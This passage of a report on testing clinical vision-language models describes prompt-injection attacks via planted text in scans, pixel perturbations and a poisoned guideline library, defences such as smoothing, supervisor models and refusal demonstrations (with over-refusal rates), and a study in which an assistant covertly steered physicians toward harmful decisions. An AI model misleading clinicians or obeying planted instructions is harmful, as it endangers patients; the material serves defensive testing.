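Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With σ at 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is 1.16. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many votes.

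Medical models often fail on noisy images, which makes the vote useless. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues) addresses this without retraining the model. It replaces the words around each class name with a few learned vectors that help the model classify noisy images. The few-shot version learns these vectors from 16 labelled images per class, and the combined version also adjusts them for each test image. The table gives results for PLIP, the contrastive pathology model, on 500 images of nine types of bowel tissue. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose answer is correct and guaranteed up to the stated radius.

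| Radius R | Few-shot, clean | Few-shot, certified | Combined, clean | Combined, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 52% | 77% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 26% | 54% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 18% | 54% | 46% |

The few-shot column is safer to rely on because the proof assumes a fixed classifier, while the combined version adjusts to each image. An attacked image would therefore produce a slightly different classifier, which the certificate for the clean image doesn't strictly cover.

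Even the largest radius is small. These images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changing every value by a single grey level gives

√150,528 / 255 = 1.52

This is already outside a radius of 1.5, and an attack at the common budget of 8/255 can reach 12.2. Hussein and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. With that many copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying 12.2 would take a σ nearly four times the whole range from black to white, which would leave nothing of the scan visible.

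The certificate gives little protection against planted words either. Adding letters that are only 10 grey levels lighter than their background and cover 1,000 pixels makes a change of size about 2.1. A certificate also doesn't mean that the answer is correct. Without learned prompts, PLIP's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 were both 11%, as expected from a model that gives the same answer to every image. Buyers should ask for the radius in grey levels and for clean accuracy at the same noise setting.

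PromptSmooth needed about 40 seconds of training and 2 seconds to certify each image, compared with almost 5 minutes for a diffusion-based method. A VLM that writes answers would be far slower. At 5 seconds per answer, certifying one scan with 10,000 copies would take about 14 hours of computing.

The model may also word the same diagnosis differently for two noisy copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by having another model sort the written answers into classes, and they extend the proof to allow for a limited rate of sorting errors. For the tumour-board assistant, the classes could be "metastasis reported" and "no metastasis reported".

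A certificate for the image assumes that the text stays the same, and vice versa, so an attacker who changes both could stay within each limit and still change the answer. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for a limited number of word changes together with a limited change to the image. Allowing more word changes reduces the size of the image change that the certificate covers. The paper tests the method on a safety filter for memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together, not on any diagnosis.

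Their filter protects only "unsafe" verdicts, which lets it use a low voting threshold τ. With p for the share of noisy copies that the filter flags, the radius for the image alone is

R = σ × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)]

If p is 90% and σ is 0.5, lowering τ from 50% to 10% doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. A cancer product could likewise report a tumour whenever at least 10% of the noisy copies show one. An attacker would then find it harder to make the product miss a tumour, but easier to cause false alarms in healthy patients.

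### Warnings in the prompt

A warning is easy to add to the prompt, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues told four models to answer in line with ethical behaviour. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), successful injections fell from 35 to 15 of 54 scenarios (64.8% to 27.8%). Some of those 15 may be ordinary misses, since the model overlooked 17% of lesions without any attack. The instruction did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

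Every image in that study showed cancer, so the results can't show whether the ethical prompt made Claude more resistant to the attack or just more inclined to report a lesion. A tester can tell the two apart by running the same prompt on images from healthy patients.

In the pen-mark study, the warning told the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks. If it had worked, accuracy with true labels and accuracy with false labels would both have moved towards accuracy with no label.

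| Model | False label, no warning | False label, warning | True label, no warning | True label, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4% | 5% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3% | 7% | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, and the change was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o followed true labels more often after the warning, perhaps because the warning drew its attention to them. No one appears to have repeated either experiment on these models' successors.

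The "immune" prompts in the brain MRI study by Akbasli and colleagues helped somewhat more. Against text that human reviewers could not perceive, they lowered the median attack success rate from 0.57 to 0.44 and raised median accuracy from 0.43 to 0.56. The median false-alarm rate fell from 0.84 to 0.67, which is well above the 0.41 measured without an attack. Three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every healthy patient.

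Developers can also put examples in the prompt. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, gave two medical VLMs examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Unlike most of the studies above, theirs measured how much the defence worsened responses to harmless questions.

| Refusal examples | LLaVA-Med v1: harmful requests answered | LLaVA-Med v1: harmless questions refused | LLaVA-Med v1.5: harmful requests answered | LLaVA-Med v1.5: harmless questions refused |
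|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 2% | 62% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% | 45% | 4% |
| 4 | 13% | 23% | 43% | 5% |
| 8 | 21% | 13% | 45% | 5% |
| 16 | 33% | 6% | 47% | 5% |

With two examples, the older model, LLaVA-Med v1, became much safer but refused nearly a third of ordinary clinical questions. The examples still did far better than chance, because if a filter refused 31% of questions at random, the model would answer about 51% of harmful ones. Mixing in examples of harmless questions with helpful answers reduced the refusals of ordinary questions.

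The requests concerned misuse, such as insurance fraud, and the team detected refusals by searching for words like "sorry". The defence therefore shouldn't be expected to stop a false finding on a scan, where the clinician's question is harmless and the right response is a correct diagnosis. The refusal rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of the remaining answers.

### Supervisor models

A supervisor model checks another model's answer before the user receives it. Clusmann and colleagues used a second copy of the same model as the supervisor. It received the first answer, searched the image for malicious content, and then either repeated the answer or wrote its own. The supervisor did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, even when combined with the ethical prompt.

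A likely reason is that the supervisor received the same altered image and had the same weaknesses. A supervisor that receives only the written answer would avoid the attack, but it couldn't check whether "no focal lesion" was true. A different model, given a masked and cleaned copy of the scan, may work better. A perturbation could still transfer between the two models, so a tester should compare which patients each one gets wrong. If both fail on the same patients, the second model adds little protection.

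The supervisor also needs to be tested on correct answers to clean scans. If it flags one in ten of them, clinicians may soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### Can radiologists recognise a fake?

Vendors often describe a clinician's review as the last line of defence. Whether it works depends partly on what the attacker changed. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues used a generative network to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms. Five breast radiologists looked for the altered images and identified between 29% and 71% of them.

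The best recent evidence is the 2026 study of fake X-rays, in which only seven of 17 radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted. The radiologists reviewed 264 images, half of them synthetic (Iversen, 2026, *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*). Once they knew the study's purpose, they did better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, correctly classifying 75% of images in the set with GPT-4o fakes and 70% in the set with fakes from RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays (ReachMD, 2026, *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study*).

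AI models didn't detect fakes dependably either. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. Fakes typically had unusual symmetry, uniform grain and overly smooth bones, but those from better image generators may not.

Fakes would be far rarer in a hospital than in the study. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and a radiologist judged 75% of both real and fake images correctly, they would wrongly suspect about 250 real images in every 1,000 examined and have a 75% chance of catching the fake. Asking doctors to look out for fakes therefore cannot replace signatures.

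The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM. Doctors can therefore read a fake image competently and reach the diagnosis the forger intended.

A perturbation too small to see leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan should find it even without suspecting an attack. Planted text may also do no harm if the doctor makes an independent diagnosis. The danger of these attacks therefore depends on whether doctors look for themselves or accept the model's output.

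### Do doctors catch wrong advice?

Experiments with misleading AI advice have had discouraging results. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to receive either correct suggestions or ones with deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model.

Doctors who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the effect as automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine. Every doctor had taken AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't prevent the effect.

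Bad AI advice may harm novices more than good advice helps them. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It involved 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each made a series of decisions about anonymised cases with the help of an AI model (unnamed in the abstract). Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the model to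 steer them towards correct options in one condition and harmful ones in the other. A panel of experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Helpful assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic manipulation.

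This experiment tested conversations with an assistant, not altered images. The assistant had instructions to mislead and could adapt its arguments to each physician. A model that misreads an altered CT has no such instructions, and it might correct itself when a doctor questions the answer. A radiologist can also check a claim about a liver lesion by looking at the scan, while many decisions in intensive care have no such direct check. The 49% figure therefore does not estimate how often doctors would accept a wrong reading of an altered scan. The abstract also describes no condition without AI, so the 47 points are the difference between results with a misleading assistant and results with a helpful one.

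The result applies most directly to an attacker who can change the assistant's standing instructions. More generally, it is strong evidence that giving an expert clinician the final decision is not enough to protect patients from a misleading assistant. A vendor that relies on human review should have to show that the review works.

### Testing the clinician's check

A hospital can test the clinician's check with past cases whose diagnoses are confirmed. It randomly assigns doctors to work with no assistant, with the assistant's answers to clean scans, or with its answers to attacked scans. No doctor should see the same patient twice. The tester records each doctor's final diagnosis, the time taken, whether the doctor opened the scan, and anything they reported as odd. The test needs ethics approval and an explanation to the doctors afterwards, because they can't know in advance which answers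 are false.

If an attack makes the assistant wrong for a share A of patients, and doctors accept a share H of those wrong answers, the share of patients harmed is

A × H

If A is 40% and H is 50%, one patient in five ends up with the wrong diagnosis. H should be measured on answers produced under attack, since doctors may find a fluent "no focal lesion" more believable than an ordinary mistake. The tester also needs to count how often doctors reject correct answers, because a warning that makes them suspicious of every answer could lower H and still do harm.

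The same design can compare workflows. One worth testing has the radiologist record a finding before seeing the assistant's answer. This takes more time and removes some of the benefit of a draft report, so the test should measure both effects.

### Testing defences together

Multiplying the failure rates of two defences gives their combined failure rate only if their failures are unrelated. Suppose a text filter alone stops 80 of 100 attacks and a supervisor model alone stops 60. If their failures were unrelated, about 8 attacks would get past both. But if the supervisor stopped only attacks that the filter also stops, 20 would get through, as many as with the filter alone.

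The complete chain therefore needs its own test, with attacks adapted to all of it. The tester can then switch off one defence at a time. With four defences, this means testing five configurations, including the complete chain, instead of all sixteen combinations. If switching off a defence makes no difference to any attack in the threat model, the hospital can remove it and save its cost.

Some defences interfere with each other. Noise added to destroy a perturbation may stop the text detector from finding faint letters, so the detector should run first. Masking may remove the only sign of an attack that a clinician would have noticed, so the product should keep the original image and show what it masked. An attacker might also use a perturbation to hide planted words from the detector, so testers should test this combination separately.

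### Measuring the cost on clean scans

Every configuration also needs a run on unaltered scans from patients with and without tumours. The tester compares missed lesions, false alarms, refusals and time per case with the undefended product. Whether a loss is acceptable depends partly on how common attacks are. If a defence lowers accuracy on clean scans by c and raises it on attacked scans by s, it improves average accuracy only when the share of scans under attack exceeds

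c / (c + s)

For the direct-answer version of *SafeMed-R1*, c is 2.7 points and s is 56.2, so the break-even share is 4.5%, or about one scan in 22. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks. Average accuracy isn't the only consideration, since an attacker may choose the patient whom an error would harm most. Still, the calculation supports using defences that lower accuracy on clean scans selectively, for example on unsigned scans from outside the hospital but not on every scan from its own machines.

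Small losses take many patients to detect. If a defence changes whether the answer is correct for a share d of patients, and the losses and gains are nearly equal, measuring the net change in accuracy to within ±h takes about

n = d × (1.96 / h)²

patients. With d at 6% and h at 2 percentage points, n is about 580. A test on 50 patients could measure the change only to within about 7 points, so finding "no significant loss" in such a test would not show that the defence is harmless.

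## Deciding on release and testing again

No law, guidance or standard in force in December 2026 appears to set a pass mark for how clinical VLMs perform under attack. A regulator may ask whether a manufacturer tested altered inputs, but a hospital has to decide for itself how many missed tumours are too many. It should write that limit down before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that the product meets.

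### Rules in the United States

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies when a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts even a USB port as a way to connect. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components.

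The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these duties. This final guidance replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February 2026 and is not itself binding. It recommends testing with malformed and unexpected inputs, and penetration testing, in which people try to break into the product. Its list of tests does not mention manipulated images or give a pass mark. A CT scan with a false sentence in its margin is still a well-formed file, so a manufacturer could follow the list without testing one.

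The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), labelled "Not for implementation", comes closer. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the FDA asks manufacturers of cyber devices in this draft to address several AI risks, including data poisoning and model evasion. Model evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong, which would cover adversarial perturbations. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the draft a priority for the coming 12 months. No final version appears to have followed.

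Manufacturers may face such questions anyway. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices. Its examples concern data control, poisoning and access to personal data, so a buyer can't assume that reviewers also asked about altered scans.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI proposes ten benchmark elements, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions. One element covers prompt injection and also counts excessive refusals as failures. Another covers repeated runs, rewording and the order of inputs. Manufacturers would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, against criteria they set in advance. These proposals are not yet policy. The discussion paper drew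 more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses these attacks more directly, but its duties for medical devices don't apply yet. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. They must also be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, which could cover a wrong label not meant as an attack. Developers must declare their system's accuracy, but the article sets no minimum.

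The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety legislation, according to a European Parliament summary. AI medical devices fall under the later date. Parliament gave the lack of finished standards as a reason for the delay, and those standards may eventually supply the test methods missing from Article 15.

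The Medical Device Regulation already requires software manufacturers to follow the state of the art in information security and to specify protection against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention manipulated images. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the provisional deal exempts machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the AI Act. Device manufacturers will therefore probably have to meet both laws from August 2028.

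### Voluntary lists of attacks

Testers can use the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check that they haven't left out a type of attack. The 2025 edition covers both predictive and generative AI. In its terms, a perturbed scan is an evasion attack, and a planted instruction in a patient's file is indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy is built around attackers, so incidental injection needs a separate entry in the test plan.

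OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice for software developers, ranked prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. In one of the scenarios it describes, an attacker hides an instruction in an image. OWASP revises the list, so a contract that refers to it should name the edition and use that edition's wording.

| Document | Does it bind? | Manipulated images | Numerical threshold |
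|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes, for cyber devices submitted to the FDA | Security in general | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | No | Unexpected inputs in general | None |
| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | No | Model evasion in general | None |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | No | Prompt injection in general | None; manufacturers would set their own |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for medical devices from August 2028 | Adversarial examples in general | None |
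| Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Security in general | None |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No | Yes | None |
| OWASP list, 2025 | No | Yes, instructions hidden in images | None |

### Who tests a general-purpose model?

Device rules depend on what a product is for. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a device has to show that the device is safe. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's paper suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their models, but device makers would still have to prove safety and effectiveness themselves.

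If a doctor uploads a scan to an ordinary chatbot, there may be no device maker. The chatbot's developer can say that it never offered the product for diagnosis. The doctor can't run a proper test, and the hospital may not know about the upload. By contrast, a hospital that connects a general-purpose model to its own image archive chooses the prompt, the image processing and the users, so only the hospital can test that combination.

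Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants the US Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Until such rules exist, a hospital can't assume an outside reviewer has examined its system.

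European law goes further towards assigning responsibility. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. That could include a hospital that turns a chatbot into a diagnostic tool, but the rule is harder to apply to one doctor's occasional upload. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. That testing concerns large-scale risks to society, so a developer could do it thoroughly without checking whether the model misses a metastasis.

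Whoever decides to use a model on patients should make sure somebody has tested it for that use. A hospital should approve specific configurations and block the rest where it can. If the hospital can't get a fixed model version, a record of the inputs or permission to run attacks, it can't test the product properly and shouldn't approve it for diagnosis.

### A release decision for the tumour-board assistant

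Suppose the hospital has finished testing the tumour-board assistant. **All the results in this example are invented.** The test included 300 patients with biopsy-proven liver metastases. Without an attack, the assistant found the metastasis in 264 and missed it in 36, or 12%. The testers then attacked the 264 cases the assistant had got right, with the product's defences switched on.

They also tested whether doctors caught the assistant's wrong answers. Doctors who read the assistant's draft before looking at the scan accepted 90 of 200 wrong answers (45%). Doctors who had to record their own finding before reading the draft accepted 12 of 200 (6%).

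The hospital multiplies the share of findings lost by the share of wrong answers that doctors accept. To be cautious, it uses the upper end of each 95% confidence interval, 52% for doctors who read the draft first and 10% for those who record a finding first. The last three columns give the resulting share of attacked patients whose metastasis could go unnoticed.

| Attack | Findings lost, of 264 | Nobody checks | Draft read first | Own finding first |
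|---|---|---|---|---|
| False words in the file header | 0 | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| False words in the scan | 8 | 6% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Pixel changes | 29 | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Altered scan and altered report | 95 | 42% | 22% | 4% |

The hospital had set a limit of 5%, the share of liver metastases that its tumour board already misses without AI. At that limit, an attack would add at most about as much risk for a patient as the hospital already accepts for everyone.

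**CT descriptions should be released for supervised use only.** Unchecked use fails even without an attack, because the assistant misses 12% of metastases on clean scans. Having radiologists read the draft first is acceptable against planted words but not against the other two attacks, both of which the outside clinic could carry out. If radiologists record their own finding first, every attack stays below the limit, so the software should hide the draft until they have saved a finding. A written policy would be weaker because a busy radiologist could open the draft anyway.

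The margin is small. Multiplying two upper limits probably overstates the risk, and the most likely value for the worst attack is 36% × 6%, or about 2%. But the same doctors read several cases, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. If the hospital's limit were 3%, it would have to run a larger test or stop using the assistant on scans from outside.

The hospital can reasonably discount an attack that alters both the scan and the report only if nobody in its threat model can alter both, not just because the combination is rare. The FDA guidance distinguishes between faults that users meet by chance and faults that an attacker can find and trigger repeatedly. A rare combination may be tolerable as an ordinary bug and still be unacceptable as a vulnerability.

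**The hospital does not approve the treatment recommendation function.** In this test, a false passage in the guideline library changed the recommended drug in 61 of the 100 cases for which the system retrieved it. A radiologist's own reading of the scan doesn't help, because it doesn't cover the choice of drug. The same passage could also affect many patients. The FDA recommends that manufacturers analyse attacks that could cause such "multi-patient harm", so the hospital can ask the vendor for that analysis. The hospital switches the function off until the vendor controls who can edit the library and displays the source beside each recommendation, then tests it again.

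**The treatment timeline was released.** The assistant also lists earlier operations and drugs from the typed records, with a link to each source. Planted text corrupted 2 of 300 timelines, which puts the upper confidence limit for the corruption rate at 2.4%. Even a rate that high would be acceptable if nobody opened the links.

The three decisions differ although the same model performs every task. The FDA's paper takes a similar approach. According to the law firm Katten, its expectations would depend on clinical significance and autonomy. The hospital would also need results for healthy patients, because reporting a metastasis that isn't there can lead to needless treatment.

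Before real use, the assistant could run in the background for a few weeks, with its answers saved but hidden from everyone treating the patients. The FDA's paper lists this kind of shadow deployment as one way to confirm a product's performance. Shadow deployment can reveal problems that prepared test files miss, such as unusual headers on one clinic's scans, but it won't measure resistance to attack unless the testers add altered cases.

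### When to test again

Approval should cover only the configuration that the hospital tested. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the FDA expects generative devices to change, including through their models and prompts. Some changes may reach a hospital without a new regulatory review. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and later make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

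Ordinary fine-tuning can make a VLM much easier to fool, as it did in *SafeMed-R1*. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is a poor guide for VLMs on this point, because its examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. However, the guidance also says that reviewers will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

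| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | The clean runs and every attack in the threat model |
| New standing instructions or retrieval settings | Planted words, misleading context, combined attacks |
| New scanner, viewer or conversion software | Comparison of the clinician's image with the model's copy, header codes, pixel changes, hidden text |
| New clinic, laboratory or guideline library | The threat model, then the attacks that the new source makes possible |
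| New published attack | That attack, if anyone in the threat model could carry it out |
| Changed filter or other defence | Attacks adapted to it, and its cost on clean scans |
| New use or patient group | The clean runs, the clinician's check and the release decision |
| Suspected attack or unexplained miss | The original case, then similar cases from the same source |

Even when nothing has triggered a retest, the FDA recommends security testing at intervals that reflect the risk, and gives annual testing as an example. A hospital could use its fixed set of attacks for most updates and reserve the slower adaptive test for new models and the annual review.

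A vendor may not announce every change, and the vendor's own supplier may change the model without telling anyone. Innolitics proposed running a performance test every night to catch such changes. Suppose the hospital submits the same 50 files each night and compares the answers with saved ones. If 2% of answers normally vary by chance, the hospital should expect about one difference a night. An alarm set for five or more differences would go off by chance about once in 310 nights. If an update changed 15% of the answers, the alarm would have an 89% chance of going off on the first night. The set should include attacked files as well as clean ones, since an update could make the model easier to fool without changing ordinary diagnoses.

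The contract should require notice of changes, a fixed version where possible, and access to the old version for long enough to compare the two. If the vendor withdraws the old version immediately, the hospital should return to working without the assistant until the new one passes testing.

### What to log

Security logs usually record events such as logins, changed settings and unusual network traffic. The FDA recommends storing them off the device, where someone who compromises it can't easily erase them. But none of these events need look unusual if a clinic sends an altered CT through the normal route. To find such an attack later, an investigator needs the content as well:

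- the original file, a code that would reveal later changes to it, its source and the result of any signature check
- the exact images and text that the model received, including header fields, standing instructions and retrieved passages
- the model version, settings, date and time
- the full answer, including refusals and warnings
- anything that a filter detected, masked or changed
- the radiologist's own finding, the time they opened the draft, and the final report.

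Saving the model's images takes little storage. An uncompressed colour image of 336 by 336 pixels takes about 0.34 megabytes, so a case with 40 slices needs about 14 megabytes, and 10,000 such cases need about 140 gigabytes. The logs contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the medical record.

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, hospitals will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months once the duties for high-risk systems apply. Six months is too short for this purpose, because a missed metastasis may not be found until a follow-up scan a year later. Keeping the logs for as long as the scans are kept would be safer.

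Suppose that follow-up scan reveals a tumour that was already visible the year before. The investigator compares the saved input with the clinic's original, then runs both through the same model version several times. If the model misses the tumour only in the altered copy, the investigator can remove the suspected words or pixel changes to confirm the cause, and search the logs for the same text or pattern in other patients. If the model misses the tumour in both, an ordinary error is more likely, unless the original was already altered when the clinic saved it.

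Logging every disagreement between the assistant and radiologists who record their findings first can alert the hospital to a problem before a tumour is missed. A sudden rise in disagreements about scans from one clinic could mean an attack, a new scanner or a changed export setting, and any of these is a reason to test again. The hospital should also report any weakness it finds to the vendor, because section 524B requires manufacturers of cyber devices to have a plan for handling such reports. A fix may take longer than for ordinary software, since no patch reliably stops a model from following planted words. In the meantime, the hospital can block the affected source or switch off the function.
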